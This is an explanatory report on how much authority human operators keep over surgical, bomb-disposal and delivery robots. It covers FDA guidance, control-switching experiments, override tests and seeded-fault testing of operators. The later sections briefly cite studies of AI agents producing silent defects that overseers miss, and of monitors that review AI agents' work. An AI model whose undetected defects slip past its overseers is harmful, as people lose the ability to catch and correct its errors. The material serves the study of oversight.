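Governments are now funding surgical robots with more autonomy. Medmarc reports that in August 2026 ARPA-H, an American health research agency, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. The argument for autonomy is stronger for strokes than for most planned surgery, because brain tissue dies while a patient waits for a specialist. Without an autonomous robot, a patient who can't reach a specialist in time may get no operation.

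### What the FDA proposed in 2026

The FDA published draft guidance on robotically-assisted surgical devices in September 2026, and its *CDRH New* (2026) lists the guidance under 24 September. Medmarc believes it is the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, describes a 50-page document on what manufacturers should submit before a robot goes on sale. The guidance includes criteria for system stability and latency, instrument motion and position, visualization, clinical data and training.

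These criteria cover much of what an assessor needs for a robot like the da Vinci. Latency determines how late a surgeon's correction arrives, and the criteria for motion and position help the assessor judge whether the instrument goes where the surgeon's hand sends it. The criteria are less useful for judging who selected the target, because an instrument can follow every command promptly and precisely while the surgeon relies on a wrong label in the picture.

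According to Medmarc, the FDA's draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems under a qualified practitioner's "direct control or supervision". The word "supervision" broadens the older formula of direct and continuous control, because a surgeon can supervise a cutter without steering it. But the draft also excludes autonomous robotic systems. A bone mill cuts by itself under a surgeon's supervision, so whether the draft covers it depends on what the FDA means by "autonomous", a term the existing scales define differently.

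The draft also excludes remote teleoperation, which it defines as operating from a console outside the patient's operating room. A console next door therefore counts as remote, even if the network adds almost no delay. Most of the MP1000's delay came from the robot and its video equipment, so a slow local robot could respond later than a fast remote one. The console's location is a better guide to whether the surgeon can walk over to the patient if the robot fails than to the length of the delay. Medmarc notes that some of the draft's recommendations may still be relevant to remote and autonomous systems, and those on latency seem the obvious candidates.

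Comments on the draft have mostly been about the burden on manufacturers. In a letter of 23 November, listed by Targeted News Service, the trade association AdvaMed asked the FDA to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want limits on the cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers to questions about animal testing and simulation.

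The questions about testing matter most for the surgeon's authority. Tests on live animals, unlike tests on cadavers, can show whether a surgeon can still intervene in time during a haemorrhage, and a simulator can test how fifty surgeons respond to the same deliberately introduced fault. More risk-based guidance could reasonably drop such tests for a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements, but dropping them for a robot that selects its own targets would be a mistake.

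The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the devices that the draft leaves out. The agency's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience with these devices to help it weigh benefits against risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the topics. On remote surgery, participants can draw on the telesurgery trials and on an expert consensus, reported in Fong's *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (2026), that surgeons can offer it safely if certain safeguards are in place. Agreeing on terms may be harder for autonomous devices. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the agency's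 priorities for fiscal year 2027.

In a separate discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA proposes grading each device on two axes, its clinical significance and its level of autonomy, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no requirements yet. The FDA also asks for views on systems that take several steps by themselves, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The two axes would suit surgical robots because they would separate the hair-transplant robot from the bone mill, which share level 3 in the 2024 review. They would work better if the FDA applied them to each decision instead of each device. SRT-H would then need little supervision while it moves an arm back to its starting position,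 but a surgeon's approval before it closes the scissors.

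## Who decides in bomb-disposal and field robots

Bomb-disposal robots keep people away from the bomb, so there is rarely anyone close enough to correct a bad choice by hand. In surgery, somebody is usually standing beside the patient if the robot goes wrong. Robots that search damaged buildings or carry parcels along pavements have the same problem as bomb-disposal robots, to a lesser degree. There is also much less public information about these robots' software than there is in the FDA's records on surgical robots.

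### What bomb-disposal robots do by themselves

Operators still drive most of the bomb-disposal robots that armies buy. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*, reports an order for 34 large T7 robots. The British Army ordered 50 of the smaller T4, which can work in narrow spaces, cross rough ground and climb stairs, according to the government's announcement, *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army*. An assessor can't tell from that description how much the software does, because a robot may climb stairs using long tracks, software that corrects its balance, or both.

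Some systems also drive themselves. The National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University developed one with funding from the US Navy's bomb-disposal technology division. The operator clicks on a target, and the robot plans a route and follows it. While the robot drives, the operator can study the surroundings and take control at any time.

The table shows how common functions typically divide the work, although any particular robot may differ.

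| Function | Operator chooses | Software chooses | When the software's part matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset arm pose | Which pose, and when | The arm's path | Something is within the arm's swing |
| Balance on stairs | Where to go | Small corrections | The robot is close to the device |
| Driving to a clicked point | Destination | Route | The route could cross a tripwire |
| Opening a door | Whether to open it | Grip, force and speed | Somebody has rigged the door |
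| Aiming aid | The target, if the aid only steadies the aim | Corrections, or the aiming point itself | The software can pick the wrong point |

In most missions the operator makes all the important decisions, and the software only saves effort. The last column of the table matters more in bomb disposal than elsewhere because the people who plant devices may want the robot to act predictably, for example by taking the shortest route.

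Balance needs particular attention on robots with legs. In October 2026 Minerva Humanoids, a Californian start-up, introduced Roger, a humanoid for bomb disposal and other dangerous work. According to InternetUA's *Новий робот дозволяє саперам знешкоджувати вибухівку дистанційно* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the operator sees through the robot's cameras with a virtual-reality headset and controls both its arms. The software handles balance, navigation and getting up after a fall.

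A tracked robot that stops beside a bomb normally stays still. A humanoid has to keep adjusting to stay upright, and a sideways step could kick the bomb. Getting up from a fall involves much larger movements, and the operator may prefer to leave the robot lying there. An assessor should list balance and fall recovery in separate rows of the inventory, and ask whether the operator can switch off each one near a bomb.

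### The British robot-dog trials

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) spent four days testing robot dogs and drones for bomb disposal, according to the Ministry of Defence's account in ASDNews, *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (2025). The robots opened and closed doors, climbed stairs, inspected improvised bombs and fired disruptors at them. Forces News' *Detect, identify, destroy* describes the scenarios as simulated. In National World's video of the event, *New hi-tech robot dogs detect and defuse bomb threats*, a speaker says the drones and four-legged robots were not yet in service. The disruptor was in service, according to Army Recognition's *UK advances ground robotic trials for threat detection and bomb disposal*.

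The ministry's account establishes less about who made the decisions than its talk of autonomy suggests.

| Step | What the ministry reports about control |
|---|---|
| Opening and closing doors | The robot did it autonomously |
| Climbing stairs | The robot did it; no detail on who steered |
| Identifying threats with the robots' sensors | Done remotely; no detail on whether a person or software identified them |
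| Detecting threats and people from the air | Drones did it autonomously, using AI |
| Firing the disruptor | The robot fired; no detail on who aimed or gave the order |

*Dogs of war*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, adds that the robot dog placed the disruptor accurately at "the ideal position", but not who chose that position. MCL (2025), a contractor in the trial, advertises autonomous navigation and precise manipulation but does not mention aiming or firing. A person very probably gave the order to fire, since that is normal practice, but these accounts don't confirm it. Even a human order to fire would not show who had picked the target, as with the robot sent to a suspicious bag.

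The most consequential automation in the trials may have been in the drones, although the robot dogs got most of the publicity. The drones watched the safety cordon, the area people must stay out of. If an operator relies on a drone's report that the cordon is empty and the software has missed someone behind a van, the operator may fire with that person in range. The operator would have chosen the target, the aim and the moment, but relied on the software to judge whether bystanders were safe. Live video would let the operator check the cordon, provided somebody has time to watch it.

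### What bomb-disposal operators want and trust

Very little research covers bomb-disposal operators. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. The personnel expected different things from a robot than from a human teammate, although some attributed human traits to it. The interviews were mainly about how operators felt about and related to their robots, so they can't show how well operators notice a robot's mistakes.

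*CMMAD Usability Case Study in Support of Countermine and Hazard Sensing* (Walker and Gertman, 2010) describes a study in which five soldiers and one ordnance technician used two robots to look for explosives, buried metal and mines at a US Army test site. They could drive a robot with a game controller while software prevented collisions, or mark a target on a map and let the robot drive there.

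Five operators carried out a search in which they could use the controller or mark a target for the robot. Four preferred the controller while searching. Four marked a target to send the robot home, and the fifth had forgotten that option and later wished he had used it. Most of them therefore kept control of the search, which needed judgement, and let the robot handle the return, which was a sensible division.

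In the mine-detection trial, by contrast, most of the three participants preferred to mark a target and let the robot do the rest. They rated their mental workload almost half as high as when they used the controller. The software classified the mines and steered around them, but whether an object is a mine is the most consequential decision in that task. The operators had a map of detector readings and no video, so they had little evidence for checking the software's classification. They asked for a camera, and for clearer signs of when the robot was acting by itself, which the developers later added.

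All six participants said they trusted the system and wanted the army to have it, even though its mine marking was not fully working and its map showed blades of grass as obstacles. A group this small, with less than 45 minutes' training, can't represent a profession, and Walker and Gertman worked for the laboratory that built the software. The study also included no deliberate faults, so it couldn't show whether the participants' trust was justified.

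More recent evidence is mostly second-hand. The Ministry of Defence reports that operators in the Dstl trials praised the technology and suggested changes, but it doesn't say which changes. Dominic Asquith, a British special forces veteran who now works for Minerva, told reporters that every bomb technician knows the long walk to the device when the robot can't do the job. InternetUA attributes many of those walks to robots having only one arm. Asquith has a product to sell, but his complaint is plausible. It concerns what the robot can do rather than who controls it, since an operator with full authority over a robot that can't open the bag still has to put on the suit and go to the device.

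### Who may change the level of autonomy

Many field robots can both follow a joystick and drive themselves, so the operator or the software has to choose between the two modes during the mission. Only the operator can switch modes under human-initiative control, while mixed-initiative control lets the software switch them too.

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, workers with brief training drove military robots for hours while wearing protective suits, according to *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021). The robots had autonomous functions, but the responders didn't trust them and drove entirely by hand. An exhausted operator might never press the button that hands over control, so it would help if the software could take over on its own.

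To do so, the software has to detect that the operator is doing badly. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, a preprint of the same work, set out the calculation. A planner computes how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, and the software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, e. It then smooths the error over time:

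E_new = 0.06·e + 0.94·E_old

The smoothing stops a brief pause from triggering a switch. If the robot stands still, e is 0.1 metres per second, and after roughly 20 updates E passes about 0.07, the level that counts as large. The software then switches control, whether the operator or the robot has it. It doesn't switch while the robot is reversing, because an operator who reverses is probably getting out of trouble. An alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen announce each switch.

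In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, the experimenters added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made the robot worse at driving itself. In another, they distracted the operator with a puzzle about rotated shapes. Participants used both mixed initiative and a version in which only the software could switch. The researchers compared these runs with human-initiative runs the same people had done seven months earlier.

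| Simulated robot | Only the operator switches | Both can switch | Only the software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Collisions per run | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches per run | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Human initiative looks worst, but those runs came first, so practice may explain much of the difference. The other two columns are fairer to compare because the participants did both in one session, in varying order. They finished 18 seconds sooner when they could also switch control themselves (p < 0.01), though their workload was slightly higher. Giving the operator authority over switching therefore seems to have improved the result. With mixed initiative, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches.

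The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people used it to search three areas for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. A box that wasn't on the robot's map narrowed one entrance, and weak Wi-Fi delayed the video in one office. Each person used all three modes, and the order varied between people, so practice biases the comparison less here.

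| Real robot | Direct teleoperation | Only the operator switches | Both can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches per run | n/a | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operators were significantly faster with human initiative than with direct teleoperation. Mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either, which Chiou and colleagues attribute to conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software measured progress only toward the middle of the room, so it rated their progress as poor and took over. The operators then took control back, sometimes repeatedly.

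The switch counts support this explanation. Of the 15.1 switches, the software made 3.4 and the operators made 11.7, which is 2.6 more than the operators made when only they could switch. Reversing most of the software's decisions would add about that many switches. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer (r = 0.68), although it may have switched more often for operators who were already struggling.

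These conflicts matter most close to a hazard. The robot's top speed was 0.4 metres per second, so it could travel up to 40 cm if an operator needed a second to notice a switch in control and undo it. That would be only a nuisance in an empty office, but beside a bomb it could end the mission before the operator took back control.

The best argument for mixed initiative is that an operator may be unable to switch because the radio link has failed or the operator is hurt. Neither experiment tested that. Handling these cases doesn't require software that can overrule an operator who is present and steering. A robot could take over after a set period without contact and ask for permission at other times. Chiou and colleagues suggest something similar, a negotiated handover in which an operator could refuse in the middle of a manoeuvre and the software could insist in a critical situation.

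For bomb disposal, human initiative with such a fallback seems the better default. In the fallback, the robot should normally stop or retrace a known path, since continuing the mission would require new decisions with nobody watching. For a long, dull inspection in a mapped building, mixed initiative may be better, because a wrong switch does little harm and a tired operator benefits from the help. The experiments can't settle this, because most participants were students and 12 people are too few to detect moderate differences. Five years later, the 2026 survey *Tele-Traversability* still treats disagreements between operators and increasingly capable robots as an unsolved problem.

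### When the robot refuses a command

In safeguarded teleoperation, the operator drives while software checks each command against sensor data and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The software can only reject a command, stop the robot or keep it out of an area. *Tele-Traversability* distinguishes this from shared control because the software doesn't predict the operator's intent or propose another path. Whether the operator can override a block depends on the robot.

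A firm limit on the operator's commands protects best when the robot has better information than the operator. For example, onboard sensors can pick up vibrations as the tracks start to slip, before anything shows on the video. The limit is less useful when the operator knows something the sensors can't measure. Software that judges terrain by its shape may classify a bush as an obstacle because it is tall, even though the robot could push through it.

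When Walker and Gertman's mine-detecting robot found a mine, its software drew a virtual wall around it that the robot couldn't cross in safe mode. This limit was useful because the operator couldn't see a buried mine. But the robot's low-mounted laser mapped grass as solid objects, and safe mode also kept the robot from driving into those. The operator could switch to full manual control to get through the grass, but would then lose the wall around the mine, which applied only in safe mode.

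In an invented example, a robot refuses 100 commands, of which ten would have hit a mine and 90 would have crossed harmless grass. An operator who can override the robot does so correctly for 95% of the grass commands and mistakenly for 20% of the mine commands. Hitting a mine adds 100 penalty points. The table gives the total penalty when each unnecessary stop adds one point, perhaps for a short detour, and when it adds 20, perhaps because an injured person is waiting.

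| | Unnecessary stop costs 1 | Unnecessary stop costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safeguard without override | 90 | 1,800 |
| Safeguard with override | 205 | 290 |

The firm limit is best when the penalty for an unnecessary stop is small, because the operator's occasional mistakes then do more harm than all the detours. It is worse than having no safeguard when that penalty is large. The override becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 2.3 points, or 2.3% of the penalty for hitting a mine, though this threshold depends on the operator's judgement. If operators start overriding without looking after 90 false refusals, the safeguard protects nothing, so reducing false refusals would help more than any change to the override.

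A limit on movement can also trap a robot that is already inside the forbidden area. Suppose the detector finds a mine 20 cm ahead and the software forbids the area within 50 cm of it. Simple software might then block every movement, including retreat. Designers can avoid this by always allowing movements that take the robot farther from the hazard.

Designers can vary how much authority the operator has by situation. They could let the operator override individual obstacles on the map but keep the virtual walls around mines, or require the operator to hold down a second button and drive slowly during an override. *Tele-Traversability* proposes giving uncertain ground a provisional label that the operator can correct, which would suit grass and bushes.

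The survey also offers a way to measure how far the operator and the robot disagree about borderline ground:

agreement = 1 − |T_operator − T_robot| / range

Agreement between an operator and a robot can be scored by comparing the points at which each would refuse to continue. The score is one minus the difference between those points divided by the range of interest, and it can't go below zero. If an operator accepts slopes of up to 25 degrees, the robot refuses anything above 20, and the range of interest is 20 degrees, the agreement is 0.75. An assessor could use this score before a mission to find slopes where the two will probably disagree. A high score doesn't prove that either is right, since both might accept a slope on which the robot tips over.

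### One person watching many robots

Companies that run delivery or inspection robots save money when one person looks after several of them. In Chiou and colleagues' simulation, people solved rotated-shape puzzles as quickly while operating a robot whose software could take over as they did with no robot to drive. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful." The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a second robot, but nobody sees the decisions a neglected robot makes.

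An operator who divides their time equally between ten robots can give each one six seconds a minute. In an invented example, the operator looks at each robot in turn for three seconds, a robot's bad choice is visible for eight seconds before it becomes irreversible, and the operator needs two seconds to respond. The operator will catch the bad choice if it appears while they are looking at that robot or in the six seconds before they next look at it. The share of bad choices caught in time is therefore nine seconds (3 + 6) divided by the length of a full round, up to a maximum of 100%.

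| Robots | Attention per robot, each minute | Full round | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 s | 3 s | 100% |
| 3 | 20 s | 9 s | 100% |
| 5 | 12 s | 15 s | 60% |
| 10 | 6 s | 30 s | 30% |
| 20 | 3 s | 60 s | 15% |

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the operator recognizes every error at a glance and loses no time switching between screens. An operator with three robots could still have authority over every choice of this kind, but one with ten would delegate most of them, even though every robot has a working stop button and a person assigned to it.

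Most large fleets would therefore need robots that call for help. Suppose each robot averages 30 minutes of driving between calls, and each call averages one minute (also invented). If the calls come at random and vary in length, standard queueing theory gives the average wait.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 23 seconds |
| 20 | 62% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
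| 30 | 87% | 3 minutes 35 seconds |

Tripling the number of robots makes the wait more than nine times as long. A parcel robot on a wide pavement can easily wait three and a half minutes, but one that has stopped halfway across a road can't. Its software has to choose whether to go on, turn back or stay, and the choice may no longer matter by the time the operator answers. The operator therefore has to exercise authority over road crossings earlier, for example by approving each crossing before the robot leaves the kerb or by ruling out certain roads.

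The number of robots per operator therefore means little without the rate of calls, their length and the longest waits. A low rate of calls can also be misleading. A company could halve it by improving the software or by raising the level of uncertainty at which a robot asks for help, but the second change would leave more of the doubtful decisions to the robots. To tell which had happened, an assessor could review recordings of periods without calls and count the moments when a robot should have asked for help.

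## Verifying the operator's authority

An assessor who wants to verify an operator's authority starts with the log, because a company can review its robots' quiet periods only if the robots recorded what their software was deciding at the time. The assessor then tests whether the operator can override the software and whether the operator notices its errors. Finally, the assessor measures how much the operator's choices change what the robot does.

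There is no agreed procedure for verifying the operator's authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the evaluation of human oversight among the field's open problems. Some of the steps below are routine in other industries, and others are only proposals.

### What the log has to contain

The log should record three commands for every moment: the operator's, the software's, and the one the robot executed. The assessor can calculate α from these. The robot should also log its own value of α, because a mismatch between the two values means that something else, such as a safety filter, has changed the command.

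A logged α can also correct an operator's false impression of how much control they have. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes a legged robot on which α was 0.3 and fell to 0.1 when the operator moved the joystick. The software still kept a small share of control at that point, though an operator could reasonably believe that the joystick gave them all of it.

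The log also needs a copy of what the operator's screen displayed. The operator steered Arm A by hand, so the arm's logged commands would look perfect. Only the saved diagram would show that the software had classified the cracked vial as intact.

All these entries need timestamps from synchronised clocks. Suppose the operator pushes the stick at 10.00 seconds and the robot turns at 10.19, after the command has crossed the network. If the robot's clock is 300 ms slow, the log records the turn at 9.89, and the software seems to have started the turn before the operator acted.

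Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders save more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for an equivalent recorder for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. Each record of the robot's operation includes the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's.

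However, the draft requires very little else about the robot's operation to be recorded. Recording the position demanded of each motor is optional, as is recording the reason for a decision, and the draft has a field for typed commands but none for joystick input. A robot could therefore comply with the draft without giving an assessor enough information to work out α. Newer papers recommend recording more. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) argues that robot data should preserve the links between the operator's input, the robot's action, its physical execution, the safety limits and the outcome. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends saving the controller's variables and settings over time.

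*An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (McDonough, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical research device that comes closer to what an assessor needs. It mounts da Vinci instruments on an ordinary robot arm, and either a surgeon's foot pedal or the software can switch on the electric current that cuts and seals tissue. The device labels each change "pedal", "software" or "takeover", which means the surgeon's pedal has taken over from the software. In a bench test, it logged all 12 on and off events from six pedal presses in the right order.

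Even this log can be misleading, because it records commands to a switch and nothing in the device measures whether current reached the instrument. On the generator that McDonough and colleagues used, pressing a second pedal while holding the first has no effect, so a logged request may have produced no current. The label "pedal" also shows who triggered the current but not who chose the tissue.

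### The override test

The override test checks whether the operator can change what the robot is doing before it is too late. While the software steers towards one vial, the assessor gives three commands in separate runs: a full push in the opposite direction, a stop, and a change to the other vial. Each command must take effect within the intervention window, with the connection set to the longest delay the manufacturer permits. If α depends on the software's confidence, the assessor should give the commands when confidence in the wrong vial is already high, because the operator has the least control then.

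A scripted input gives the most precise timing for the machine, and the assessor can then add a human reaction time. In the table, the gripper turns towards the cracked vial from 60 mm away, with a round-trip delay of 378 ms. The windows come from the earlier stopping-distance calculation. The response times are invented and include 189 ms for the command to reach the robot.

| Command | Operator's reaction | Robot's response | Total | At 100 mm/s (window 411 ms) | At 20 mm/s (window 2,811 ms) |
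|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 250 ms | 230 ms | 480 ms | Too late | In time |
| Full opposite push | 250 ms | 490 ms | 740 ms | Too late | In time |
| Change of target | 1,000 ms | 2,090 ms | 3,090 ms | Too late | Too late |

The opposite push takes longer than the stop because a filter smooths the joystick signal. The change of target takes longest because the software has to update its estimate of what the operator wants. At the higher speed, all three controls work, but none of them effectively overrides the robot. At the lower speed, an operator who wants the other vial has to stop the arm first. Stopping is harmless at a bench but might cause harm if the gripper were holding a blood vessel closed.

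McDonough and colleagues ran two tests of this type. When someone pressed a pedal while the software was running the cutting current, the software's output switched off and the pedal's came on 11 ms later. The software could not resume until someone deliberately re-enabled it. This requirement makes the system safer for the operator than Zhou and colleagues' arm, where the model regains control automatically. The 11 ms does not include the device's response to the pedal, for which the design allows another 30 to 40 ms.

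In the other test, the software stopped renewing its command without switching the current off. The device cut the current after an average of 503 ms, during which a tool moving at 20 mm/s would travel about 10 mm. The device itself reported both times, and no instrument was connected. An assessor should check such figures with a separate sensor or a high-speed camera.

Even if a stop command works in all ten test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, so it is worth scripting many runs from different starting positions. Some commands will also fail by design because a force limit or safeguard blocks them. The assessor should list these as limits on the operator's authority and check that operators know about them.

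Timing a stop is routine on industrial machines. Timing the other two commands, and testing all three at the longest permitted delay, are proposals. Marano and colleagues suggest similar indicators for surgical robots, including the time from request to action, override rights and handover time, but nobody has validated them.

### Seeded faults

An override is useful only if the operator notices a reason to use it. To test whether the operator does, the assessor introduces errors and counts how many the operator stops in time. At the bench, for example, the software could label a cracked vial as intact. The vial would hold coloured water instead of the toxic contents.

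Suppose an operator would miss 5% of such faults in the long run. The chance of catching any one of them is 0.95, so the chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. An operator with a miss rate of 5% or more would therefore get through 59 faults without a miss less than one time in 20. That is the sense in which a clean run of 59 supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For any other miss rate m, the number of faults needed is

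n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

rounded up, which is roughly 3 divided by m.

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The assessor has to decide beforehand how many faults to use and how many misses to allow. An assessor who keeps adding faults until the operator catches 59 in a row will eventually pass almost every operator.

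The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent. If six operators face ten faults each, an operator who has stopped watching may miss several together. A common correction divides the number of faults by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of faults per operator and ρ measures how similar one operator's results are to each other. With ρ at 0.2 (an invented value), the 60 faults count as about 21 independent ones, and a test with no misses rules out only miss rates above 13%.

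The faults should vary, and some should leave the robot moving normally. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect.

The assessor must also count how often operators stop a correct grasp, because an operator who stops every grasp will also catch every faulty one. The most demanding standard Gaube and colleagues describe requires people to intervene when outputs are wrong and trust the system when it is working well.

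Some robots also have automatic monitors that catch errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which deals with companies that review the work of their own AI agents, proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that neither the monitors nor the people catch. That is the right measure of safety, but it can make the operator look more effective than they are. In a hypothetical case where a monitor catches 90 of 100 faults and the operator catches two of the other ten, the whole system has caught 92%, but the operator has caught only 20% of the faults that reached them.

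Operators who expect faults will probably do better in a trial than in service. They know someone is watching, and the trial ends before the work becomes monotonous. Faults are also much more frequent in a trial, so operators are more likely to find one when they check.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a control room at an Israeli dairy, where an alert signals that one of 30 milk containers is empty and ready for cleaning. A faulty sensor causes a false alert about once a month, or roughly once in 4,000 alerts. If the operator believes it, cleaning fluid ruins the milk. At that rate, the dairy would take about five years to produce 59 false alerts. An assessor who has only a week must make faults hundreds of times more common, which changes the behaviour being tested.

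A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. Operators who miss a third of the faults when they are looking for them are unlikely to do better in routine work, where even operators who missed none may miss many.

The best compromise is probably to insert faults rarely, over several months of normal work, after telling operators that this will happen but not when. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. On a robot, each fault would need a hidden safeguard that stops the arm if the operator doesn't.

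*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software written and tested by AI, proposes tracking the catch rate over time and comparing how often people override the machine with how often it is wrong. The comparison needs no seeded faults. If an arm has made 20 errors in 1,000 grasps and its operator has never overridden it, the operator isn't checking effectively. But 20 overrides wouldn't prove that the operator is checking effectively, because all 20 grasps could have been correct.

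### Measuring the operator's influence

An operator can pass these tests and still have little effect on what the robot does, because the software is nearly always right and the operator nearly always agrees. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that effect:

influence = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as which vial the robot picks up, and Y is the software's part in it, such as which vial it recommended. The entropy H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome beforehand. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the software's part, and Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human. The ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is 0 if the software's recommendation completely predicts the outcome and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all. They call this ratio the human's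 causal responsibility, but "influence" is a safer word because the ratio doesn't measure who deserves blame.

Suppose there are two vials, the software recommends each half the time, and the operator follows either recommendation 90% of the time. The two outcomes are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left is −0.9·log₂(0.9) − 0.1·log₂(0.1), or 0.47 bits, and the influence is 0.47. If the operator follows the software 99% of the time, the influence falls to 0.08.

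The formula doesn't account for whether the operator was right to disagree. In the next table, the software recommends the wrong vial in 10% of grasps.

| Operator's behaviour | Follows the software | Influence | Right vial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 100% | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides only the software's errors | 90% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Overrides one grasp in ten at random | 90% | 0.47 | 82% |
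| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 | 10% |

The careful operator and the random one have the same score, and the operator who tosses a coin has the highest. An operator who always does the opposite of the recommendation scores 0, because an observer who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome perfectly. The score does not measure judgement, so it has to be reported with the catch rate, which does.

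An average influence score can understate the importance of rare overrides. An operator who overrides one grasp in 1,000 has an influence of about 0.01, even if that override prevented the year's only serious accident. The assessor should therefore calculate the score separately for each consequential decision in the inventory.

The model also doesn't account for time. Douer and Meyer show that it can give the same score to an operator who must approve each action and one who can only veto actions. These two roles are very different on a slow connection, so the score can't replace the override test.

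### Calculated, measured and felt influence

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two experiments with students. Participants judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, while software showed its own classification as a red or green light. In the first experiment, half of the 60 participants did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one. All of them worked with both a weaker program, which classified about 69% of items correctly, and a stronger one, which classified 87% correctly.

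The second experiment gave 30 people the hard task and the stronger program. In one condition, the program weighed the two types of error as the participants did. In the other, it gave so much weight to avoiding passing a defective item that about half of its red lights were false alarms.

The calculated influence in the table is the influence a perfectly rational person would have. The measured influence comes from what participants did, and the felt influence comes from a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7.

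| Task | Software | Calculated | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Hard, second experiment | Stronger, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard, second experiment | Stronger, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted people's behaviour fairly well, except when people with the hard task had the stronger program with the same priorities. They should have kept 12% of the influence but kept nearly half. They did worse than the program would have done alone, because they overestimated their own ability. Keeping more influence made their results worse, so an assessor shouldn't treat a high influence score as a pass.

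Felt influence correlated strongly with measured influence across the six group averages (r = 0.94). The match was closer than in the experiments on the sense of agency, where people often failed to notice how much the computer was doing. This is probably because Douer and Meyer's participants saw every recommendation and immediately learned whether they had been right. Group averages can also match closely even when individuals misjudge themselves. More recently, *Looks Fine to Me* found misplaced confidence, which is a reason not to rely on people's own reports when errors are hard to see.

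At the dairy, the operator's calculated influence was zero. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.8% chance that the container is empty, and checking loses a quarter of an hour of production. The cheapest policy is therefore always to obey the alert, so the operator contributes nothing beyond pressing a button. Yet four of the five employees questioned by Douer and colleagues held the operator largely responsible for obeying a false alert.

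### Replaying a mission with a different choice

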